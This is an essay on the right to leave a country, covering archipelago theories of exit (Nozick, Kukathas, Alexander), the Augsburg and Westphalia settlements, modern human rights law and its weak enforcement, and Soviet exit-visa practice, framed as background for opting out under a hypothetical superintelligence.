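# The right to leave a country in a world of sovereign states, and what its record implies for opting out under a superintelligence

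## How is the system of states like an archipelago with a right to leave?

Under international law, everyone has a human right to leave any country, including their own. This wording dates from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The right applies to some 200 states, which differ widely in what they let people own, say, teach and worship. No higher authority makes those states honour it. Apart from some protection for refugees, no state has to admit a foreigner who has left another.

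The same arrangement now matters to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers imagine a world run or guarded by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Some of their proposals would let people decline the system's plans for their lives or move to a community that is run differently. Anyone who opted out this way would depend on a right to leave, and most of what we know about such rights comes from states.

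In the usual picture of the state, each state has final authority in its territory, and outsiders may not intervene there. Political scientists call this principle Westphalian sovereignty, after the peace treaties of 1648. The right to leave fits badly with it because a person holds that right against a government, and only other governments are strong enough to back the person's claim, but the principle forbids them to intervene.

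In a 1970 book on how people respond when a firm or a state gets worse, the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic responses exit and voice. Exit is leaving a state or community, and voice is trying to change it from inside by voting, protest or complaint. An exit regime is a set of jurisdictions together with the rules and powers that decide who may leave one for another. The system of states is an exit regime, and philosophers have imagined others.

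The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (1998), in *O arquipélago liberal*, compared the society of states to a sea with many islands. Each island has its own authority, and most of the inhabitants are there by accident. Ships constantly cross between the islands. Conventions govern conduct at sea and a few powers deal with piracy, but nobody commands the archipelago. In his view, this order stays liberal because no hierarchy stands above the states and a norm of free exit prevails. He says the norm prevails because most states do not recognise the right of other states to hold their nationals against their will.

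Kukathas qualifies the second point. Many states still claim the right to keep their nationals from leaving, and some of the states that reject this claim admit very few immigrants. The comparison is therefore weak at both the border a person leaves and the border they hope to cross next. Kukathas thinks refugee law is critically important here, especially the rule of non-refoulement, which forbids sending people back to a place where they face persecution or comparable serious harm.

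An archipelago model describes a good political order as many communities with different rules, whose members are free to leave. Robert Nozick, Kukathas and Scott Alexander each developed one. They disagree about the purpose of exit, and even more about who should protect the right to leave.

### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick spent most of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defending a minimal state, one that does nothing but protect life, liberty, property and contracts. He conceded that such a state may seem unexciting, and he responded in the last part of the book, which begins with a thought experiment about utopia.

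In Nozick's model, you imagine a world to live in, and it comes into being together with its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, so anyone who can think of a better world imagines it and goes there, and the people in that world may do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would itself be stable. Nozick noticed that this definition is circular but did not pursue the problem. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that a stable world in this model is the same as a utopia, because everyone in it judges it, by their own standards, to be the best available. Nozick does not let you stipulate what the other inhabitants want, because you could then fill any world with people who by definition adore it.

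People differ in their values, and in how they weigh the values they share, so no single world will be stable for everybody. If the process ends, it ends in many utopias with different residents. Nozick likens the model to what economists call the core of an economy, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by breaking away and dealing only with each other.

Leaving costs nothing in this model and nobody can prevent it. When Nozick projects the model onto our world, communities take the place of worlds, and both of those conveniences disappear. Bader works out what follows, and a little notation makes his point plain. Let u(A) be the value a woman puts on life in her own community, u(B) the value she puts on life in another, and c the cost of moving. She moves only if

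u(B) − u(A) > c.

Among the imagined worlds c is zero, so if she stays, she likes nowhere else better. Where c is large, her staying shows only that nowhere else is better by more than c. A community that threatens her family in effect raises c. Bader therefore counts a lasting community as a utopia only if it would also last without coercion and without any cost of moving. Likewise, a country's low emigration can come from contentment, poverty or a guarded border, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

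Nozick proposes a "framework for utopia" for the real world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, it enforces peace among voluntary communities and protects their freedom to recruit members and each person's liberty to enter and leave. The communities need not be libertarian. Socialists may found one and hold everything in common, provided they force nobody to join. In a later essay, Nozick took Israel in the 1970s as a good example of people choosing freely whether to live this way. About six per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz when they had a reasonably attractive alternative.

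Nozick doubts that anyone knows enough to design the best society, and he asks readers to imagine cavemen trying to settle the question for all time. He prefers a filtering process in which people set up many kinds of community, members leave the bad ones, and everybody learns from where they go. This process depends on exit, because if a community can keep its members by force, outsiders lose out too: they can no longer learn anything from its survival.

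Nozick is much less definite about who protects the right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he calls the framework equivalent to the minimal state and yet allows that it might have no central authority. It is hard to see how both can be true. Nozick expects trouble from "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern of community. If they stop people from leaving their community, someone has to intervene, and a body with a standing right to do so in every community is a kind of central authority.

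### Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Kukathas starts from the claim that it is wrong to force people to act against their conscience. Since people disagree deeply about how to live, he concludes that the basic virtue of a free society is toleration. Toleration, as he uses the word, is little more than indifference. People have to put up with their neighbours but need not respect them or even talk to them.

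Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) bases a theory of the free society on the freedom to associate and to leave. It replaces the familiar hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities with an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. People associate with whomever they like, and each association may make rules and enforce them on its members, including rules that restrict speech, worship or the careers of women. Those who cannot accept the rules leave. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003) explains the metaphor: the sea is the liberal society, the associations are the islands, and the whole is liberal because people can move between islands, however illiberal any one of them may be. Most liberals think freedom to associate and to leave is necessary, but Norton observes that Kukathas is unusual in thinking it is enough.

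The title is also a contrast with Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, about the Soviet labour camps, which Kukathas recalls in *Plato and Hobbes*, a recorded talk. The camps were islands too, but a single power ruled them and the inmates could not leave. In the same talk, he objects to two older metaphors, Plato's ship of state and Hobbes's state as a giant body, because both assume from the start that society is closed, when in fact borders shift and people cross them.

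The word "overlapping" matters in Kukathas's description. He holds that sovereignty is a matter of degree and gives the example of Australia, where several governments share authority. The High Court has held that governments cannot extinguish Aboriginal land titles at will. The federal government could in principle repeal the 1975 law against racial discrimination, which also protects those titles, but this is politically impossible. A person in such a society answers to several authorities at once and may be able to quit one without quitting the rest. States overlap much less, though they bind themselves by treaty and belong to international organisations. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat 2021) describes Kukathas's communities as sovereign in enforcing their worldview on their own territory, which makes them sound much more like states than his Australian example does.

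Kukathas holds that an authority is legitimate as long as the people under it acquiesce. Staying can count as acquiescence only if leaving is possible. For leaving to be possible, he requires in the 1998 article that other associations be willing to take dissenters in, and that the institutions of the wider society not recognise any association's authority to refuse them permission to leave.

Refusing to recognise a captor's authority does not free the captive. In a lecture, Kukathas (2001) imagines a "Federation of Liberty" whose members use force only in defence. No group in the Federation has a right to keep its members, and outsiders don't have to send back anyone who escapes, but they may not use force to fetch anyone out. A captive may appoint someone to act in her defence, which helps only if she can get word to them. Would-be rescuers may not demand to look inside a community, which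 may jam outside broadcasts and bring up its children without any idea that another life exists. Kukathas accepts that even slavery could survive under these rules. He still prefers the Federation to a union with a central court that could order interventions, because he distrusts any power from which there is no appeal.

Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave even if leaving is very hard and they don't know their alternatives. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) quotes his reply to people who say that leaving is often too hard for the freedom to be real: "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom." Norton reports Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his locality, has family, friends and pride in his skill, and may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. Norton disagrees with Kukathas.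 He thinks exit has to be a real option, which in a modern Western country requires at least an education and some other way of making a living.

### Alexander's UniGov

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the most detailed mechanism. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014, reprinted on Slate Star Codex Abridged) argues that people have good reason to care about the culture around them, but that in one shared society they can shape it only by restraining each other. He therefore imagines a wizard with a map of an unsettled archipelago, who gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives, social-justice activists, and people who want to lose weight and avoid doughnuts at work each start their own. Each colony has a charter and whatever form of government it likes, including absolute monarchy.

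The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov. Its first power is to ban war. Every community contributes to a common army, whose only job is to stop one community from invading another.

That job quickly grows, because UniGov also deals with externalities, the harms one community does to others. If some islands emit enough carbon to threaten the rest and refuse to stop, the army makes them stop.

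UniGov also protects communities from unwanted outside influence, which Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others' ideas and media. Nobody may broadcast into a community that objects, or bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without technology.

The remaining powers concern the people inside. Alexander's example is a daughter who grows up atheist and lesbian in a conservative Christian colony, "Christiantopia". UniGov keeps an embassy nearby. When she decides to leave, she can walk in and ask for a free ticket out, and the next day an aircraft takes her to an island that suits her better.

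If anyone blocks a resident's way to the embassy, threatens her family or uses the slightest coercion to keep her from leaving, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields. Alexander is being flippant, but the punishment is severe because the community has to fear UniGov more than it minds losing her.

UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher into every community, because a child may not know that leaving is possible or may have learned to think it wicked. Whatever else their parents teach them, all children take a class about the other communities and learn where to find the nearest UniGov representative. This is a large exception to the rule about outside influence, since Christiantopia must allow the class even though it may shut out every film and newspaper in the archipelago.

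The list of destinations in that class begins with the capital, which UniGov governs directly as a neutral place. The capital admits anyone, while other communities may turn newcomers away. The list ends with a reminder that anyone who gathers enough supporters can get a ship and settle somewhere new.

UniGov has one power that makes leaving harder. If parents moved to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, for example, and left once their children had grown up, UniGov would charge them higher taxes afterwards. Alexander recognizes that it would be awkward to make the daughter pay the colony that oppressed her, and suggests that the tax might go to UniGov instead, but she would still be charged for leaving.

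UniGov has an army, a tax system, an embassy within reach of every resident and a teacher in every school, and nearly all of this serves to keep people free to leave. That is more than Alexander suggests when he writes that UniGov "does very very little" and likens it to the libertarians' night-watchman state. It is what a global enforcer would look like, with the power and the mandate to make every jurisdiction let people leave. Alexander calls it a pure case to compare ourselves with. He does not offer it as a practical plan, since the world has no empty frontier left.

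### Six conditions of exit

It is useful as a pure case because removing its powers one at a time shows which of them the daughter needs in order to leave.

Her ability to leave depends on six conditions. The first is permission, which means that no authority, including her colony, may lawfully veto her departure. She also needs knowledge, because without the class she might never think of leaving or know where to ask. She needs means, because without the free ticket she might know all about the next island and be unable to reach it. She needs a destination, because the ticket would be useless if the capital stopped admitting people and no other island would take her. She needs safety from reprisal, for the people she leaves behind as well as for herself, because she might stay if she feared what the elders would do to her parents. Finally, she needs an enforcer, because without UniGov's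 army the other five conditions would last only as long as Christiantopia chose to respect them.

UniGov's other powers support these indirectly. The ban on war stops a colony from invading the island that took in its people, and the limit on outside influence keeps the islands different enough that moving is worthwhile. The checklist of six is this reference's own, not Alexander's. Kukathas would reject some of it, since he holds that a person can be free to leave without knowledge or means.

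On paper, Alexander's archipelago meets all six conditions. Nozick's framework protects people against force, which covers permission and safety from reprisal, but his minimal state doesn't pay for anyone's travel, and he leaves open how people would learn of their alternatives and who would do the enforcing. The system of states comes closest to Kukathas's archipelago, since he uses international society as his working example. States declare a right to leave, and the Universal Declaration adds a freedom to receive information across frontiers. Human rights law forbids persecution, but the government that must apply it is often the one making the threats. Nobody pays the leaver's fare, only the leaver's own country has to let them in, and nobody is responsible for making a government let people out.

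| Condition | Nozick's framework | Kukathas's archipelago | Alexander's UniGov | States today, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes | Yes: outsiders recognise no right to hold members | Yes | Yes, as a declared right |
| Knowledge | Left open | No | Yes: a compulsory class | In part: freedom to receive information |
| Means | No | No | Yes: a free ticket | No |
| Destination | In part: any willing community, or a new one | In part: any willing association | Yes: the capital, or a ship to found a new colony | In part: return to one's own country, and non-refoulement |
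| Safety from reprisal | Yes: protection against force | In part: nobody has to return those who escape | Yes: punishment for any coercion | In part: human rights law, and non-refoulement |
| Enforcer | Unclear: a minimal state, or no central authority | No, by design | Yes: UniGov's army | No |

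## What does the right to leave promise, and who can enforce it?

States today promise a right to leave but appoint nobody to enforce it. An older version of the promise, which developed in the Holy Roman Empire, did have enforcers. The Empire was a loose union of mostly German territories under an elected emperor. Two religious settlements let people there leave a ruler whose faith they did not share, and foreign monarchs guaranteed the second.

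### The settlements of 1555 and 1648

The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Section 24, as translated in *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* from German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), allowed subjects of either faith who disagreed with the choice to sell their property and settle elsewhere with their families. They first had to pay their tax arrears and a reasonable sum for release from servile obligations, but they faced no deadline for leaving. The historian Robert Selig's *The Idea and Practice of the Ius Emigrandi* describes this as an emergency right, which the princes granted because they feared unrest and civil war if dissenters had no way out.

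The right had large gaps. Section 17 excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. Section 23 forbade a ruler to take another ruler's subjects under his protection, so no outside ruler could back people whose lord refused to let them leave. Selig counts serfs among those who could leave, but the German wording he quotes lets their lords decide whether to release them.

The settlement also allowed customary charges on people who left, and rulers soon exploited this. It covered only charges that already existed, but in 1556 the bishop of Würzburg introduced a new tax on all subjects who moved to foreign territory. In terms of Bader's inequality, rulers who could no longer forbid people to leave could still raise the cost of leaving.

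The Peace of Osnabrück, one of the 1648 treaties that make up the Peace of Westphalia, was more generous, partly because it made leaving less necessary. In GHDI's translation, Article V allowed people who had practised their faith in their territory in 1624 to go on doing so. Other dissenters, including later converts, could worship at home, attend services nearby and send their children abroad to schools of their own confession. Their neighbours could not shut them out of guilds, inheritances or churchyards because of their religion.

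Dissenters could still leave, and their ruler could still order them out. Either way, they could sell their property, or keep it and have someone manage it. They needed no passport to come back and inspect it, go to court or settle debts.

The time limits in section 37 bound the ruler. He had to give people who already held the other faith when peace came at least five years to leave, and anyone who converted later at least three. He also had to give emigrants certificates of their birth, trade and good conduct, and he could not overtax what they took with them or hold them back on the ground that they were serfs. The section is included in an Italian translation from 1648, reprinted in Acta Pacis Westphalicae's *Die Westfälischen Friedensverträge vom 24. Oktober 1648* (2004).

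GHDI's introduction to the treaty credits it with ending rulers' right to make subjects conform or emigrate. That seems too strong, since the treaty itself provides for subjects whose lord orders them to leave. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled some 20,000 Lutherans. According to GHDI's *The Salzburg Protestants are Driven out of Austria and Settle in Prussia*, many of them travelled to Prussia between April and July 1732, so they had far less than three years to prepare.

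Article XVII obliged every party to the treaty, including France and Sweden, to defend all its articles against anyone, including the archbishop, whatever their religion. An injured party first had to try a friendly settlement or the courts. If neither had resolved the dispute after three years, the other parties had to come to its aid, and the Latin text allows them to take up arms. On paper, this guarantee is stronger than any in a modern human rights treaty.

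The guarantee was of little use to an emigrant. The procedure was designed for princes and crowns, and a Lutheran farmer had no standing to start it. The guarantors also had their own reasons for acting or not. When France and Sweden invoked the guarantee against Prussia in 1757, they were joining a war over Prussia's invasion of Saxony, and nobody's right to emigrate was at issue.

The Empire's own courts also failed to protect the right. In 1723 the Imperial Aulic Council, one of its two highest courts, held that taking away the subjects' right to emigrate offended against German liberty, but Selig reports that nobody could enforce the ruling against the king of Prussia. Rulers of the time increasingly banned emigration altogether because they thought a large population made a state rich. Selig dates the wave of bans from a French decree of 1669, so France, a guarantor of the right in Germany,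 was among the first to abolish it at home. The emperor issued a ban too, in 1768.

### Did 1648 found the sovereign state?

These clauses fit poorly with the usual story that Westphalian sovereignty began with the Peace of Westphalia. The treaty set how many years a prince had to give a convert to leave and obliged the king of France to help if the prince refused, which is the kind of interference that the principle of sovereignty forbids.

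In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that the rule of non-intervention, which we call Westphalian, has almost nothing to do with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. He traced it to the eighteenth-century jurists Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel. He also argued that rulers have professed the rule ever since and broken it whenever it suited them, which is the hypocrisy his title refers to.

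In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), Andreas Osiander argued that the German princes did not become sovereign in 1648, because the treaties confirmed a territorial authority that remained subject to the laws of the Empire. He also rejected the view that the Thirty Years' War was a struggle of independent states against an emperor who wanted to rule Europe. Osiander thought this view came from wartime propaganda, which later historians believed because they lived in a world of sovereign states and were looking for its beginning.

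The legal historian Heinhard Steiger, in *Concrete Peace and General Order*, supports much of this. In his account the treaties settled the disputes of one war but did not give Europe a constitution, and the princes remained subject to imperial legislation, courts and enforcement. But he keeps the part of the older view that says the treaties made peace between equal powers with no pope or emperor above them, and he thinks they confirmed a change already centuries under way.

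Krasner and Osiander seem to be right about non-intervention, which is the part of the debate that matters for the right to leave, though the principle is still called "Westphalian". In the Empire, a right to leave existed before the principle did, and for a time some parties had the legal power to intervene to protect that right. Emigrants gained little from this power because those who held it had no particular interest in them.

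### What the modern right covers

The right of 1555 belonged to religious dissenters. Over the eighteenth century, writers who held that people form states by agreement concluded that people must also be able to leave them. The French constitution of 1791 guaranteed everyone the freedom to leave. Selig thinks emigration became a human right only when it was grounded in this idea of agreement.

Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave the right to leave international recognition in 1948 and added a right to return to one's own country. During the drafting, the Soviet delegation proposed adding that people could leave only in accordance with the procedure set by that country's laws. The amendment, which failed, would have made the right worthless against the governments it was meant for, because a state that required exit permits and never issued them would still be following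 its own procedure. Before the final vote, Andrei Vyshinsky, speaking for the Soviet Union, objected to the whole Declaration because he held that human rights could not exist apart from the state, and the Soviet bloc abstained.

The Declaration is a UN General Assembly resolution and does not bind states as a treaty does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a treaty, binding on the more than 170 states that have ratified it so far. Its Article 12(2) repeats the right to leave, and Article 12(4) forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of the right to enter their own country. A person who leaves therefore keeps a claim to return but gains no claim to enter any other country. McDonnell (2024), in *Challenging Externalisation Through the Lens of the Human Right to Leave*, notes that the right also appears in almost all the major human rights instruments and that lawyers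 generally accept it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Zieck (2018) reports in *Refugees and the Right to Freedom of Movement* that the drafters of the Covenant faced so many possible exceptions to the right to leave that someone suggested taking it out and leaving it for a later convention. Under the exceptions they settled on in Article 12(3), a state may restrict departure to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may also suspend the right, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

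Almost any government can classify almost any refusal as a matter of "national security" or "public order", so the right to leave depends heavily on how strictly others interpret these terms. The UN Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant, published its interpretation in 1999 as General Comment 27. McDonnell (2021), in *Protecting the Right to Leave in an Era of Externalised Migration Control*, arranges the requirements as a series of questions: whether the state has interfered with the right at all, whether a law provides for the interference, whether it is proportionate, and whether it is consistent with the person's other rights.

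A law restricting the right to leave must be precise and may not let officials decide as they please. The restriction must also be necessary for one of the listed purposes, and the Committee divides proportionality into three tests.

Suppose a state bars a man from leaving the country because he owes a large tax bill. The ban must make him more likely to pay. It must also be the least intrusive measure that would work, so it fails if the state could simply seize his house instead. And the harm to him must be in proportion to what the state stands to gain. In *Riener v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a ban that had kept a woman with tax debts from travelling for about nine years. The court accepted that a state may restrict travel to collect taxes, but it found a violation because the authorities had kept renewing the ban automatically without checking whether it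 still served that purpose.

A restriction that passes these tests can still fail because it discriminates. The Committee gives the example of a rule that a woman may leave only with a man's consent or escort. It also says that a state may not keep people in merely because they hold "state secrets". More generally, it says that "the relation between right and restriction, between norm and exception, must not be reversed", meaning that restrictions must remain the exception.

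Because international travel usually requires a passport, the Committee also holds that the right to leave includes a right to obtain one. The state of nationality must normally provide it, even to citizens who live abroad. The Committee is also concerned about petty obstacles, such as high fees and demands for a supporting statement from an employer or relative. But it found no violation when Finland refused a passport to a citizen abroad who was avoiding military service, because the refusal had a basis in law and was necessary for national security and public order.

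### What a person can do when the state refuses

Suppose the passport office rejects a woman's application. Her first step is to go to a court in her own country. This is often the only step that can get her out quickly, because a domestic judge can order the ministry to issue the passport and expect it to obey. But it is also the step that depends most on the government she is trying to leave. The judges may answer to that government, or the law may let them review only whether the ministry followed the rules. Sometimes she learns of the ban from a border guard and has no written decision to challenge.

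She has to take this step in any case, because international bodies generally refuse to hear people who have not tried the remedies at home. They make an exception when those remedies are useless or unreasonably slow.

Her next step may be a complaint to the Human Rights Committee. It can hear her only if her state has ratified both the Covenant and a separate Optional Protocol, as about two-thirds of the Covenant's parties have done. The United States has ratified only the Covenant, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. The complaint is in writing and costs nothing. The state gets a chance to reply, and then the Committee publishes its "Views". If it finds a violation, it normally asks the state to provide a remedy and to report back within 180 days.

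The Committee has several times found for people living abroad whose own governments denied them passports. In 2004 it considered the case of Loubna El Ghar, a Libyan citizen living in Morocco who wanted to study in France and could not get a passport from the Libyan consulate. It found a violation and asked Libya to issue the passport without delay. It had decided a series of similar cases against Uruguay's military government in the early 1980s.

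McDonnell observes that most of the Committee's cases on the right to leave concern states refusing or revoking the passports of nationals living abroad, so most of the complainants had already left. People still inside the country have more to fear from complaining and are less likely to find a lawyer or even know that they can complain. In terms of the six conditions, a person must already have some knowledge, means and safety from reprisal to complain to the Committee.

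If the government ignores the Views, the Committee can write to it again, meet its diplomats and name it in a report. The Committee cannot fine anyone or issue a passport, and most governments deny that the Views bind them. A government that wants to avoid even this scrutiny can withdraw from the Optional Protocol. Belarus did so, with effect from 2023, after the Committee had found against it many times.

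If she lives where a regional human rights court has jurisdiction, that court is a stronger option than the Committee. Europe, the Americas and Africa have such courts, but Asia does not. She normally has to choose between the court and the Committee, because the Committee will not examine a complaint while another international body is examining it. In Europe, the right to leave is in Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain and Turkey have never ratified that protocol.

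*Stamose v. Bulgaria* shows this route working. Stamose, a Bulgarian studying in the United States, took paid work that his visa did not allow, and the United States deported him in 2003. Bulgaria then barred him from leaving the country for two years and told him to hand in his passport, under a law aimed at nationals who had broken another country's immigration rules. The government argued that if Bulgarians misbehaved abroad, other countries might make it harder for all Bulgarians to get visas. Stamose challenged the ban in the Bulgarian courts and lost, because the judges considered only whether the law permitted it, not whether his case required it.

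In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held that Bulgaria had violated Stamose's right to leave, because the authorities had imposed the travel ban automatically, without regard to his circumstances. The court also considered it draconian for Bulgaria, which his offence had not directly harmed, to stop him from travelling to any foreign country. The case matters to lawyers because the court refused to let a state confine its own citizen to help other states control their borders. The judgment brought Stamose compensation and set a precedent for future applicants, but the two-year ban had expired long before, so the ruling came too late to help him leave when he wanted to.

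States are legally bound to carry out the European court's judgments, and a committee of the member governments checks whether they do. Russia's record shows the limits of this enforcement. In 2006, in *Bartik v. Russia*, the court found that Russia had violated the right to leave by refusing a travel passport to a man because he had once had access to state secrets. Russia had promised to abolish that restriction when it joined the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court. In 2018, in *Berkovich v. Russia*, the court ruled for another group of applicants caught by the same restriction. The Council's last resort is expulsion, which it used against Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Expulsion punished the government, but it also left Russians unable to go to the court about anything Russia did after September 2022.

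### Why other states may not simply step in

The committees and courts have only other governments to back them up. Under the Covenant, one state may complain about another if both have agreed to the procedure, but no state has ever made such a complaint.

The UN Charter adds a further obstacle, because Article 2(7) denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Within months of the Universal Declaration, states were disputing whether emigration was such a matter. The Soviet Union was refusing to let Soviet women who had married foreigners leave with their husbands. Chile, whose former ambassador's son had married one of these women, took the matter to the General Assembly, where Soviet delegates answered that it was an internal affair. In April 1949 the Assembly declared the policy contrary to the Charter and recommended that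 the Soviet Union withdraw it, but the Soviet Union kept it for the rest of Stalin's life.

Most international lawyers would now side with the Assembly. When a state has accepted a treaty on a subject, that subject is no longer purely domestic, and outsiders may discuss it, investigate it and condemn what they find. Article 2(7) therefore restricts only compulsion, and it makes one exception, for enforcement measures under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Security Council may order these once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A government that quietly keeps its people from leaving may not threaten the peace, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a finding that it does.

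The Security Council came close to the subject in August 2021, when the Taliban had taken Kabul and thousands of Afghans were trying to get out. In resolution 2593, it said it "expects" the Taliban to keep their commitments on safe departure. China and Russia abstained even though the resolution did not invoke Chapter VII. Governments that want to press harder have to act on their own, for instance by withholding trade.

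### Do the treaties change what states do?

A right that no one enforces might still work if signing a treaty changed how governments behave. Political scientists have tested this by scoring each country's conduct each year and comparing states that ratified a treaty with those that did not.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, was the first very large comparison of countries that had ratified human rights treaties with countries that had not. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified a treaty were often no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes they looked worse. Hathaway argued that ratifying improves a government's reputation abroad and puts little burden on it, because hardly anyone checks whether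 it complies, so ratifying can substitute for real improvement.

Such comparisons are difficult because governments choose whether to ratify. A government that already behaves well may sign because it won't have to change, and a brutal one may sign to relieve pressure. In neither case has the treaty caused the conduct that follows. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), tried to separate the effect of a treaty from the reasons for joining it. She used factors that affect the likelihood of ratification but should not affect conduct directly, such as how difficult a country's constitution makes it to ratify. She found modest improvements on several rights, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, where people had reason to use the treaty against their government and enough freedom to try. She found little effect in stable autocracies.

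Christopher Fariss pointed out that the scores make later years, when more states had ratified, look worse than they were. Researchers take the scores largely from annual human rights reports, whose writers have become better informed and more demanding over the decades, so the same conduct gets a worse score now than it did in 1980. When Fariss corrected for this in a 2018 article, ratification was associated with better conduct. His result undermines Hathaway's more pessimistic finding, although the correlation does not show that the treaties caused the improvement.

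None of the three examined the freedom to leave as a separate outcome. Hathaway's measure of civil liberties combines many freedoms, Simmons's tests of the Covenant concern matters such as fair trials and religious freedom, and Fariss studied physical abuses such as torture and killing. The data for a direct test exist, since the CIRI Human Rights Data Project gave countries a separate score for freedom of foreign movement for the years 1981 to 2011.

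Until someone runs that test well, Simmons's explanation is the best guide. She argues that treaties work through voice, as people sue, organise and vote at home. This is discouraging for exit, because the governments most determined to keep their people in tend to allow the least voice.

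## How did the Soviet Union keep people from leaving?

In 1948 the Soviet delegation tried and failed to make the right to leave depend on the procedure set by each country's laws, but the Soviet Union applied that rule to its own citizens anyway. Under its 1970 statute on entry and exit, a citizen who wanted to go abroad needed a passport for foreign travel and an exit visa, which was the state's permission to leave. Officials issued both "in accordance with the prescribed procedure", which they never published. No Soviet law expressly guaranteed a right to leave, according to *Implementation of the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1977), a report by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US body made up mostly of members of Congress. The commission also surveyed 1,035 recent emigrants. Of those who had left since the Helsinki conference of 1975,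 79 per cent said nobody had ever shown them official instructions on how to apply.

Leaving without permission was a crime. The Central Executive Committee of the USSR's 1934 decree *Counter-Revolution and High Treason* listed flight abroad alongside espionage and made the penalty death by shooting. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Russia* (1992) describes two articles on leaving in the Russian republic's 1960 criminal code. Article 83 punished crossing the border without permission with one to three years in prison. Article 64 made "flight abroad" treason, punishable by ten to fifteen years in prison or death.

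Prosecutors preferred the treason charge. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sentenced for "Betraying the Motherland", 1968* (1968) reported that in practice the authorities treated any attempt to settle abroad as treason. The Chronicle was a bulletin that dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. It described the case of Anatoly Gurov, a soldier who fled from East to West Berlin, came back the same day to fetch a colleague, and served ten years.

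### Applying for an exit visa

Family reunification was almost the only reason for emigrating that the Soviet state accepted, and in theory only Jews, Armenians and Germans could use it. An applicant needed a *vyzov*, a certified invitation from relatives abroad. Even asking for one was difficult because censors read the post. One man in Leningrad wrote ordinary letters to a relative in Israel and hid the words "Please send a vyzov!" in tiny script along the fold. Many invitations disappeared on the way or went to the visa office instead of the person invited.

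Next she had to tell her employer. For years, applicants needed a character reference signed by the director, the Communist Party secretary and the trade union. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Degrading Process Discourages Many Soviet Jews from Applying for Visas* describes workplace meetings at which colleagues publicly cast the applicant out. Some people lost their jobs or rank just for asking. By 1977 a simpler certificate had replaced the reference, but applicants still had to request it at work.

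A woman applying to leave needed written consent from her parents, however old she was, and from any former husband. When Leonid Varvak, a scientist with three children, tried to apply, his mother-in-law had not agreed to let her daughter go. He tried to notify her formally through a notary. According to A Chronicle of Current Events, the notary's office replied that the Ministry of Justice forbade it to forward letters mentioning Israel and the visa office. The office would not put this refusal in writing. It also would not forward his complaint to a court, although only the notary's office could do so.

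People who wanted to leave had to apply to OVIR, the Office of Visas and Registration, a branch of the interior ministry. They had to submit their papers in person, without a lawyer, and they got no receipt. The law gave officials a month to decide, but the wait could last half a year. Officials gave their answer by telephone or in person, almost never in writing and very often without a reason. Applicants could not appeal to a court, because the Moscow City Court had held in 1970 that such decisions were for administrators, not judges. People whose applications OVIR turned down, most of them Jewish, became known as refuseniks. They had to wait a year before they could ask for a review, which was reduced to six months in 1976.

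Those who got permission to leave paid 400 rubles for a passport and visa. Anyone emigrating to Israel also had to renounce Soviet citizenship, which cost another 500. A young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month, so the two fees came to about eight months' pay for each adult.

Emigrants also lost their practical claim to return when they renounced citizenship. A US government paper on emigration in 1975, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *USSR* folder on Soviet Jewry, cites a Soviet statement that 300 emigrants had applied to return and 15 had received permission.

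### Why officials said no

Officials gave the dissident Victor Nekipelov several reasons for not letting him leave. In September 1977, according to A Chronicle of Current Events, an OVIR major told him that he had no reason to go to Israel because "you have nothing to do there". The following July a colonel in Moscow refused him "on security grounds". Nekipelov replied, the Chronicle later reported, that he had never had access to state secrets and that the real ground was his opinions. Officials had earlier brought up his twin brother and his son.

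Secrecy was the most useful of these grounds for refusal because it is sometimes legitimate. Most governments would hesitate to let a missile designer emigrate the week after he resigned, and the Covenant allows restrictions for national security. But to keep such restrictions limited, someone has to define what counts as a secret and how long knowing it remains dangerous, and someone other than the official who refused permission has to review the decision.

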